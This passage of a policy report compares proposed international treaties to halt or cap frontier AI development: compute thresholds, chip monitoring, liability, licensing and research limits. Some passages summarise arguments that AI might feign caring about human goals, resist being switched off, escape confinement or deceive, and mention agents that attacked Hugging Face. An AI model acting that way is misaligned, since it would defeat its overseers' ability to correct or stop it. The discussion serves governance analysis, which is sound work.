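| TAISC | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | No such laboratory | 10²⁴ |

### Articles I to III: the thresholds

Article I contains the definitions and Article II the main duties. Each state must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban covers militaries as well as companies. Developers of systems between that level and the lower Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, may proceed if they show that they are following suitable safeguards. The draft's examples include information security, outside audits, estimates of the probability of various accidents, and predictions of the model's dangerous capabilities.

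The upper limit would have applied to models that companies had already built, because the draft has no exception for them. GPT-4, then eight months old, had been trained with about 21 times the permitted compute. Since the draft also prohibits possession and use, any state that joined would have had to make companies withdraw GPT-4 and delete their copies. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, a policy paper from the same autumn, described 10²⁴ FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT".

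The lower limit of 10²¹ FLOP is very low. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed would reach it in about 37 days, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten thousand times higher. In the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, regulation starts between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft would therefore also burden universities and small firms, but regulators would see many more of the runs that might matter.

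Miotti wanted developers in the regulated middle tier to carry the burden of proof, as operators of nuclear plants do. Ideally, they would show that they understand how their system reaches its conclusions. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this in practice, so regulators might have to rely on broader risk assessments. The strictness of the middle tier therefore depends on which safeguards each government accepts.

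Article I also contains a technical slip. It defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train large models at lower precision, with 16 bits or fewer per number. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern training run from both thresholds. One extra sentence converting every format to a common unit could fix this.

Article III requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold and account for better training methods. Heim and Koessler thought regulators might need to revise thresholds every couple of months. The draft has no voting rule for these meetings. Article VI makes an international agency responsible for adjusting both thresholds, but the parties would still have to create it, and it's unclear who could change the figures until they did. A later draft by the Machine Intelligence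 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, uses the same starting figure for the upper limit, 10²⁴, with monitoring from 10²², according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

### Articles IV to VIII and XI: who would enforce it

Article IV requires each state to prepare and test a plan for halting dangerous AI development quickly, for instance by stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, or by cutting off access to a model already in service. Miotti describes drills in which regulators would simulate an emergency and time how long it took them to stop a run or withdraw a model.

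Article V requires states to report the amount and location of their "large concentrations" of advanced chips. The reporting must allow outsiders to verify what the declared sites are doing and to detect secret ones. The draft doesn't specify how many chips make a large concentration, so a government could declare its biggest data centres, leave out a cluster of a thousand A100s, and claim to have complied. At full speed, that cluster would reach the Moratorium Threshold in about 37 days.

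The treaty would give nobody the right to inspect anything when it came into force. The parties only promise to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators (Article V) and an agency to verify compliance (Article VI). Such talks can be slow. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Until the talks finished, enforcement would depend on national regulators, each supervising its own country's companies.

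The remaining duties are lighter:

- Under Article VII states work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI.
- Article VIII sets up a hotline between leaders and a similar channel for developers. It also obliges states to report dangerous projects and suspected violations, and to protect whistleblowers.
- Article XI lets any state adopt stricter rules, including rules based on test scores or dangerous capabilities instead of FLOP.

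None of the fourteen articles contains a penalty for a state that breaks the treaty.

### What comes from the nuclear and chemical treaties

Miotti and Wasil cite the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and several passages of their draft treaty follow them closely. Article IX, in which states promise to negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race, adapts Article VI of the nuclear treaty. The preamble's passage about making every effort to avert a catastrophe also comes from the nuclear treaty. Article XIII likewise lets a country withdraw when "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but requires six months' notice instead of the nuclear treaty's three.

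The draft treaty borrows most clearly from the Chemical Weapons Convention in its closing articles, where the wording on ratification, later accession and the UN Secretary-General's role as keeper of the treaty is nearly the same. The draft's Article XII, on settling disputes through consultation, also resembles the convention's provisions on disputes. The draft requires parties to declare their hardware, much as the convention requires them to declare how many chemical weapons they have and where.

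The AI draft differs in two important ways from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties it is modeled on. The nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons, whereas the AI draft holds every party to the same cap. That is fairer, but it places the greatest burden on the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI and whose participation matters most. Both older treaties also came with inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency was already operating when states signed the nuclear treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention created its own inspectorate.

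The draft AI treaty would take effect after two ratifications, compared with 65 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China could therefore bring it into force without waiting for anyone else. But the two ratifying countries need not have any frontier developers, so the treaty could also be in force for years without affecting any frontier training runs.

### The ban on AGI in Article II

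The fourth paragraph of Article II obliges each state to "prohibit the development and use, for civilian or military purposes," of human-level AI, AGI, ASI and other highly dangerous systems. The paragraph refers to neither threshold, so a state would have to ban an AGI regardless of how many chips it was trained on.

Article I treats human-level AI and AGI as the same thing, defining both as AI that achieves "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and isn't confined to a narrow field. It defines ASI as AI that exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains. Neither definition specifies which humans to compare the system with, how many tasks make a wide variety, or who runs the tests. The AGI definition is easier to meet than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. A model with poor long-term memory fails their standard but could well meet the treaty's, so some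 of today's models may already be illegal under the treaty.

Several general duties support the ban. The fifth paragraph of Article II requires states to investigate credible threats and to report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspect of developing, or trying to develop, highly dangerous AI. Article I includes AGI and ASI among "dangerous artificial intelligence systems", so the emergency plans of Article IV would presumably cover them. A whistleblower could report an AGI project of any size under Article VIII.

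No article in the draft enforces the AGI ban separately from the compute cap. The draft has no test for AGI, doesn't require developers to get a licence before trying something new, and appoints nobody to decide whether a given model is AGI. The detailed checks in Article V concern chips, and their stated purpose is to find training above the Moratorium Threshold. For the cap, inspectors can count chips and hours, but to apply the AGI ban, a government would need evidence of what a system can do or what its makers intend.

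### Two training runs

Suppose a laboratory in a member state plans a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly larger than the one behind DeepSeek-V3.2. The first paragraph of Article II prohibits the run regardless of the model's purpose or the laboratory's precautions, and the government must forbid it. If the laboratory goes ahead anyway on a thousand A100 chips at full speed, the run will cross the Moratorium Threshold after about 37 days and finish after about six months. If the government has declared the site and checks it, officials have several weeks to notice the run and use their emergency plan.

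Suppose a small laboratory has found a much better training method and plans a run of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half the Danger Threshold. One A100 can finish it in less than three weeks. Neither the cap nor the rules for the regulated band apply, so the laboratory needs no audit or permission. One chip would hardly count as a large concentration of hardware, so nobody has to declare it.

If the result is AGI, the fourth paragraph requires the laboratory's government to prohibit its development and use, but by then it has already been developed. The government may also not find out unless an employee speaks up or the laboratory publishes its results. It could forbid use of the system, but the paragraph omits the words "transfer" and "possession", which appear in the rule on the cap. On a strict reading, the laboratory could keep the model's weights, or even sell them abroad.

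The ban has more force if the laboratory announces its plan beforehand, because the government would then have reason to suspect an attempt to build AGI and would have to investigate and inform the Security Council before training began. OpenAI's stated mission is to build AGI, so a member state that applied the text literally would have to report the company today, even if OpenAI kept every training run below 10²¹ FLOP. The Security Council could then discuss the matter, but the United States and China can each veto any action against their own developers.

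### When the ban would end

Article II sets no end date for the AGI ban and no condition for lifting it, so the fourth paragraph, read alone, bans AGI outright.

Other parts of the draft leave room for AGI later. In the preamble, the parties affirm that human-level AI and superintelligence should be developed only once the international community is confident that people can control them. Under Article VI, the agency may lift the Moratorium Threshold if it finds "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy both safely. But Article VI does not mention the separate ban in Article II. If the agency lifted the threshold to permit AGI, states could allow larger training runs but would still have to ban AGI.

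This looks like an oversight. Courts interpret a treaty in light of its preamble and purpose, and here both point to a conditional ban. The parties could also amend the text by agreement. But the wording would support a country that wanted the ban to be permanent.

However, the condition may be very hard to meet. The agency is supposed to discover how to control highly powerful AI, but the draft doesn't allow it to train anything above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's *Taking control* would exempt MAGIC from the moratorium so that its scientists could study stronger systems. The treaty has no such exemption, and there are good reasons to leave it out. An international team that doesn't know how to control AGI is no safer than a company that doesn't, and one exception would encourage every government to ask for another. Without the exemption, the agency would have to find its compelling evidence in theory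 and in small models. If those were too weak to teach it enough, the conditional ban would in effect be permanent.

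## Anthony Aguirre's proposal to stop short of AGI

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty forbids AGI in one paragraph but gives governments tools only for enforcing the compute cap. In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre (2024) also relied on compute, proposing an indefinite limit so that nobody could build AI that is better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023, but he says the essay gives only his own opinions. In March 2025 he expanded the essay into *Keep The Future Human*, which defines AGI without reference to compute and proposes separate rules for AGI.

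### What changed between versions

The first version of Aguirre's proposal dates from November 2023. In the early versions, his target was "superhuman general-purpose AI", and he proposed to stop it mainly by limiting the total compute used to train a neural network and the speed at which it runs. The September 2024 version gave no figure for either limit, but another early version suggested 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running.

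The current caps are 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the speed limit is now 10,000 times higher. Aguirre had estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does. The old limit would have held such a model to roughly human speed, which mattered to him because people can't supervise a system that works far faster than they do. Under the new limit, the same model could run at least 10,000 times as fast, or as 10,000 copies at human speed. He now relies on the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and has added legal liability and licences to deal with AGI.

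### Why he would stop before AGI

Aguirre thinks people would probably lose control of AGI, for several reasons. Developers don't know how to make an advanced AI care about what people want, and training it to behave well may only teach it to act as if it cared. Even if they solved that problem, they would have to choose between an AI that obeys every order, including harmful ones, and an AI that sometimes overrules its owner. Competition would also push people to hand over decisions. A chief executive whose rivals follow an AI's excellent advice has to follow her own AI's advice too, and ends up approving whatever it recommends. If one country seemed about to obtain an AGI it could control, its rivals would have strong reasons to steal or destroy it.

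Aguirre accepts, however, that autonomous AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, since societies already manage many clever people. He proposes stopping earlier because he thinks AGI would not stay at that level. It could design better versions of itself, and its owners would be under pressure to let it.

Aguirre appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory, to argue that superintelligence can't be controlled. Roughly, a controller needs as many different responses as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", though he admits that the formal results are less thorough than in pure mathematics. The law doesn't support a claim that strong. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without tracking every molecule of air, because it regulates only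 one quantity, and people might likewise need to control only a few things about a superintelligence, such as whether it stays switched off. But a system that resisted being switched off could make even that very hard.

Much of his case against AGI therefore depends on AGI leading to superintelligence, which he says is not inevitable. If governments could hold AI at expert level, mass unemployment and conflict between states would still be reasons to avoid AGI, but the argument that people could not control it would be much weaker.

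### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre defines AGI as AI that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. The examples in the table are his. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, MuZero taught itself to play games, and o3 is an OpenAI model that reasons step by step.

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
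| Generality | It has a wide range of uses, does things nobody specifically trained it to do and can learn new tasks | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system does so across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

He would allow systems with one or two of these properties because people can stay in control of a system that lacks any one of them. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A highly intelligent general system that only answers questions leaves its user to act on the answers, and a personal assistant of modest ability can act on its own but can't do anything very clever. He calls such systems "Tool AI". They can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is, and he would regulate them accordingly.

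The proposal is weakest on systems that are general and intelligent but passive. Developers can turn a chatbot into an agent by writing a program that calls it repeatedly and carries out its instructions, and a system that can easily be converted this way is autonomous under Aguirre's definition. He concedes that a very capable general system may be hard to keep passive. He suggests deliberately training models to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Few of today's leading models would count as passive. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through many steps without a person directing them, and Aguirre counted o3 as strong in intelligence in early 2025. Some current agents may therefore be AGI by his definition.

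### How he would enforce it

Enforcement would start with developers reporting the compute they use for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation, first as quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof. The count is much broader than Epoch AI's and includes preparing data, fine-tuning and training any other model whose output went into the new one. Suppose a company trains one model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it to write the training data for a second, which takes another 5 × 10²⁶. Each run is below the cap of 10²⁷, but the second model's total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ exceeds it. The count excludes failed models that people chose to discard, as well as the compute used to produce data that a person has since significantly changed. Companies would no doubt disagree about which changes are significant.

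Aguirre's cap on training compute is about twice what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, and a thousand times higher than the cap in Miotti and Wasil's draft. He also caps running speed, at a level he converts to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He calls both figures starting points, and says a compute limit is unlikely to prevent socially disruptive AGI unless it is quite low.

Liability is Aguirre's quickest means of discouraging AGI below the caps. Legislators would declare it "abnormally dangerous" to create or operate a system with all three properties. Its makers would then be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for the harm it does even if they had been careful. They would also be jointly and severally liable, so victims could claim from any of the companies involved and leave them to divide the bill. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross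 negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would be crimes. He hopes these risks would deter companies from building AGI until they could make it controllable.

A company could return to ordinary liability, under which victims must prove fault, through one of several "safe harbours". It could show an approved auditor or agency that its system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. Or it could simply report that the system falls below a compute threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

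Liability can't fully substitute for a ban, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sees a 1% chance that its AGI will cause $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. If it expects to earn $50 billion, strict liability won't stop it. Personal liability adds a deterrent, but only for executives who behave very badly. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong long-term tool for preventing large-scale harm. He wants it because legislators could clarify it at once, before regulators have written detailed standards, and because the same law could let judges order a company to stop.

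Licensing would eventually take over much of this work. It would have five tiers, and the upper tiers would require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
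| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, with a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

Aguirre proposes enforcing the caps through the chips. Each advanced chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, as many phones already do. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could license a fixed amount of computing and withhold the next licence if the user broke the rules. It could also limit which chips connect to one another. The governor would locate a chip by timing its signed reply to a message. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves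 the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Aguirre would require regular permission for any connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about a thousand H100s. A cluster just below that line would need more than 30 years to reach the training cap.

The international part would come in stages. The US government would first ask companies not to start runs above the cap, and would set up registration and chip controls within about a year. It would then negotiate with China and any other country that makes advanced chips to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would send reports to this agency as well as to national regulators, and the caps it agreed with member states would become law in those states. Countries that joined would get technical help, while export controls would keep high-end chips from those that stayed out.

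### Two systems under these rules

Suppose a company plans an agent that can do research, write software and run a business at expert level without supervision. Training will take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of the cap. The agent has all three properties, so it belongs in tier 3. The company needs approval for its safety plan before training and a much stronger safety case before release, and strict liability applies throughout. But if the company satisfies the regulator, it may lawfully build AGI. Aguirre describes his provisions as a prohibition on "full AGI", yet the table forbids only systems above the caps.

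A rival with better methods might build an equally capable agent with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If legislators set the compute safe harbour at 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest level he allows, the rival could escape strict liability by reporting its training compute and keeping its running speed below 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, though it would still need a tier 3 licence. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 were each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so this safe harbour could remove much of the deterrent. Legislators could close the gap by denying the safe harbour to any system with all three properties.

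Like other rules based on capability, licensing can fail when a company misjudges what it is building. A company that honestly expects to build a tier 2 system will only register, and may discover afterwards that it has built AGI. Aguirre himself warns against developing systems first and deciding later whether they are deeply unsafe.

A narrow system above the caps gets stricter treatment. Suppose a laboratory wants to use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins. The cap applies to any AI model, so the run would be illegal however harmless its purpose. The tiers are worded less clearly, because tier 4 is for a model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean only a model that already has all three properties. This matters little for now, because AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly one five-millionth of the cap.

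### Whether the gates could reopen

The caps have no end date. The agency could lower them as training methods improve, or raise them if it judged that safe. Aguirre suggests provable guarantees as the standard for that judgment. His early versions ended by saying that humanity should not develop superhuman general-purpose AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever." The current ending calls on humanity to close the gates, and the web edition of *Keep the Future Human* also leaves open the option of going further, given strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue.

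Aguirre does not say that any level of capability should be permanently banned. He allows that people might one day choose to let machines run the world, provided they understood AI deeply and everyone had a say. He comes closest to a permanent ban in a footnote, where he says he thinks it would be wise to forbid systems that are dangerous by design, such as those built to replicate themselves, escape confinement or deceive. He gives no condition for allowing them later, but such systems could exist at many levels of capability, so forbidding them would not rule out any particular level.

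In this report's terms, Aguirre's proposal is a conditional prohibition above the caps and a demanding licensing scheme for AGI below them. If no developer could give the guarantees that tier 3 requires, the licensing scheme would keep AGI off the market. Companies might still be able to train it, because training requires only an approved plan.

### Lost benefits, chip controls and tools that must compete

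The obvious drawback of the plan is that it gives up whatever good AGI might have done. Aguirre replies that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as saying that models of GPT-4's generation could drive 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth. Scientists with good tools could also make many of the discoveries that people hope for from AGI, if more slowly. He admits that slower cures would be a real loss but still thinks it is better to wait, because almost everyone will get the benefits later, whereas a mistake could be irreversible. People who die of a curable disease in the meantime will not get those benefits. His argument holds only if the risk of catastrophe is large enough to outweigh their loss, and he gives no estimate of either.

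On hardware, Aguirre points out that Apple can already lock a stolen phone remotely and that Intel and IBM sell processors with features they can unlock later. A first version of his scheme could use features that AI chips already have, though a robust one would need new designs. Ordinary users would hardly notice, because Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card, would take about 96,000 years to reach the training cap. He expects objections over privacy and concedes that, within a country, the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation. Several governors could share control of a chip, so that no single government could switch it off. That might reassure China, though a country able to make its own chips could leave out the controls. He accepts that the United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

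Better training methods are a harder problem. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in five years. The agency could lower the cap to match, but it would then have to outlaw new models no bigger than GPT-4 and monitor far more clusters. He grants that compute might eventually become irrelevant and that governments would then have to regulate by risk or capability. By then, the caps would have given governments more time and some practice in controlling AI.

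Tool AI also has to compete with agents. Aguirre wants developers to combine several limited components whose exchanges people can read and check, though he acknowledges that this may take more work than training one powerful agent. He answers that compute caps would rule out the powerful agent and make the safer design the practical choice. But the caps are too high to rule out the kind of agents companies were already running in 2026. Liability and licensing would have to restrain those agents, and even then a company could gain an advantage by gradually reducing supervision of its tools, as the chief executive in his example does with her AI adviser.

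## The MIRI draft agreement against superintelligence

Aguirre would let a company build AGI if it could satisfy a regulator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop AI development much earlier. Its draft treaty names only superintelligence but would ban any new training run larger than 1/500 the size of Grok 4's, along with much of the research that makes training more efficient.

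Four members of MIRI's technical governance team wrote the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, apparently an earlier one. Both set the same limits on computing power, but the paper's version gives the United States and China far more control and restricts less research.

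| Subject | Version on the book's website | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, who may add others |
| Approval of medium-sized training runs | Automatic after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency extends its review | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
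| Inspection of a suspected site | Needs a majority of the council | Needs consensus in the council |
| Research on AI other than machine learning | All restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Possible checks on researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

### The argument behind the draft

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Developers don't write an AI's goals into it, and nobody can tell from its parameters what it will pursue in a new situation. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Nobody would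 survive to correct the mistake, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban before anyone gets close to building one.

Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough reason for governments to support the draft, because regulators of nuclear plants already act on far smaller risks of far smaller disasters. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The case for a halt also depends on the risk falling during it, which requires people to make progress on alignment while they are barred from training stronger systems.

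### Articles I to III: the ban and its governors

Under Article I, states may not develop or deploy ASI "by any means", or seek to. They must also prevent anyone in their territory from doing so, and may not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The ban on these activities matters more in practice than the ban on ASI itself, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence, and a ban on the finished system alone might apply only after someone had built it.

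Article II defines ASI as an AI so far beyond people in cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no regulator could safely test for that, the parties presume that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't need to prove what a system can do or what its makers intend, as they would under Miotti and Wasil's ban on AGI.

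A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement from day to day. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. After 30 days, the change would need the Executive Council's approval. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

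### Article IV: the limits on training

The training limits have three main levels, plus a stricter cap on further training of models that already exist.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from both countries' inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

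These figures apply to post-training as well as pre-training. Developers must count total operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so they can't get under a limit by switching to less precise numbers. Miotti and Wasil's definition did not prevent that.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they cap training compute instead. They set the cap slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, to leave some room for better methods. They call their numbers guesses.

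The middle level would burden even harmless work. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a diagnostic model with 3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about three weeks. The group must give the technical body its code, let officials examine the patient records under supervision, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both visit the site and sign. The technical body could spare the hospitals some of this, because Article IV lets it presume approval for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe. It could also let such projects exceed the cap.

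### Articles V to VII: the chips

To enforce limits on training, governments need to know where the chips are. Article V requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the training cap.

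The book's limit would apparently be lower, since a note on its website describes 16 chips as twice the number that the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They think intelligence agencies could locate data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Large data centres would stay where they are and admit inspectors. Article V would give states 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, and they would update the register every 90 days. But the paper's appendix allows about two years to find the clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, so a government that followed it would be in breach of Article V for most of that time.

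Chips already on the black market are another problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, in violation of United States export controls. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in under three hours.

Article VI extends the monitoring to new chips, from the factory until someone installs them in a declared facility. A plant that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. The supply chain is concentrated enough to make this plausible. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it does for its nuclear facilities. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile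 them and then leave.

Inspectors would next have to determine what the chips are being used for. Under Article VII, they could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so with slow connections a company could still run its existing models for customers but could not train a large new one. If the technical body couldn't tell whether a facility was complying, the facility's owner would have to switch off the AI hardware.

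### Articles VIII and IX: the limits on research

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power needed
- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, or to evade the training limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

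The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must forbid. The ban would also cover funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden work, and lending equipment for it.

Scher and colleagues admit that restrictions on research are "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative because better methods would weaken the training limits. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without asking permission. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold, or around two years' progress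 at the usual rate.

Scattered training is a more immediate threat. Someone could hide 1,600 H100s by putting sixteen in each of a hundred buildings, and no single site would be large enough to need declaring. If the chips could work together over the internet without losing speed, they would reach the cap in about a week. Connecting them for this purpose would be illegal, because Article II counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to find the buildings. For now, slow connections make such training inefficient, and the drafters want to keep it that way.

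The later version's wording may be too narrow. The website version restricts any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, while the later one covers only "significant" or "dramatic" improvements. Yearly progress can also come from many small gains, each of which could be too small to count. The technical body would then have to use its power to redraw the boundary, or let the gains accumulate.

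For enforcement, Article IX relies on national agencies that can punish researchers, and on interviews and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They accept that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers could escape notice. Other researchers have since studied how states might check compliance.

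### Why AGI would be caught too

Article II defines superintelligence but not AGI, though the drafters intend to stop before AGI. Their commentary defines AGI as human-level performance in every cognitive domain. It says AGI would probably come before superintelligence and could speed up its development, so the drafters want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

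Most of this effect comes from the training cap. The table compares the cap with Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train five models. The last column shows how long after each model's release a developer could lawfully train an equally capable one, if the cap stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP and training methods became three times as efficient each year. For a model that used *m* times the permitted computing, the wait is ln *m* / ln 3 years.

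| Model | Training compute as a multiple of the cap | Wait for a lawful equal, without research limits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 1.3 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 1.6 years |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 2.8 years |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 3.8 years |
| Grok 4 | 500 | 5.7 years |

All five models would be illegal to train today under the agreement, and so would an AGI that needed as much computing. But without the research limits, a company could lawfully train a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 by late 2027. The cap therefore delays such models, and the research limits in Article VIII are needed to prolong the delay.

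A developer could instead try to reach AGI by improving a model it already has. The cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training would prevent a major upgrade, since it is about a five-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The draft doesn't specify how to count consecutive runs toward the cap. A company might ask to train the same model ten times, just below the cap each time, though inspectors could refuse.

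Software that makes better use of an existing model is harder to stop. A programmer might connect several copies of a model, give them tools and improve their instructions without changing any parameters, so the training limits wouldn't apply. Article VIII's first category covers only training methods, which leaves the general duty not to advance toward ASI as the only restriction. Scher and colleagues recognise that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better, and they want the technical body to watch for this.

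The draft also has no separate rule against AGI like the one in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. If a laboratory reached AGI with very little computing power, governments would have to argue that its research was forbidden or that the system was a step toward superintelligence. Either argument would probably succeed. But an AGI that already existed when the agreement took effect could stay in use, and some scholars think today's models qualify as AGI.

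### What people could still do

Companies could keep running models they had already built, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 such models as of mid-2025. Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession would have forced companies to delete them. Scher and colleagues point out that many are already free to download, so a government couldn't recall them.

Under the draft agreement, ChatGPT would remain available, but OpenAI could give it only modest further training. Hobbyists could train small models at home, and universities could train somewhat larger ones with permission. Scientists could keep developing AI for a specific purpose, such as finding drugs, modelling the climate or controlling a factory robot, as long as their work didn't advance general ability toward superintelligence. Factories could keep making AI chips, most of which would run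 existing models.

### Countries that stay out, disputes and force

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the rules to cover countries that haven't signed.

The first means is trade. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. Sales of other advanced chips would need the technical body's authorisation, and "advanced" covers any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a newer one, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and computers. Companies in non-member countries could still rent AI chips located inside member states, under monitoring. A country that joined would get access to chips of its own. Scher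 and colleagues expect this offer, together with pressure from the United States and China, to bring in nearly every country.

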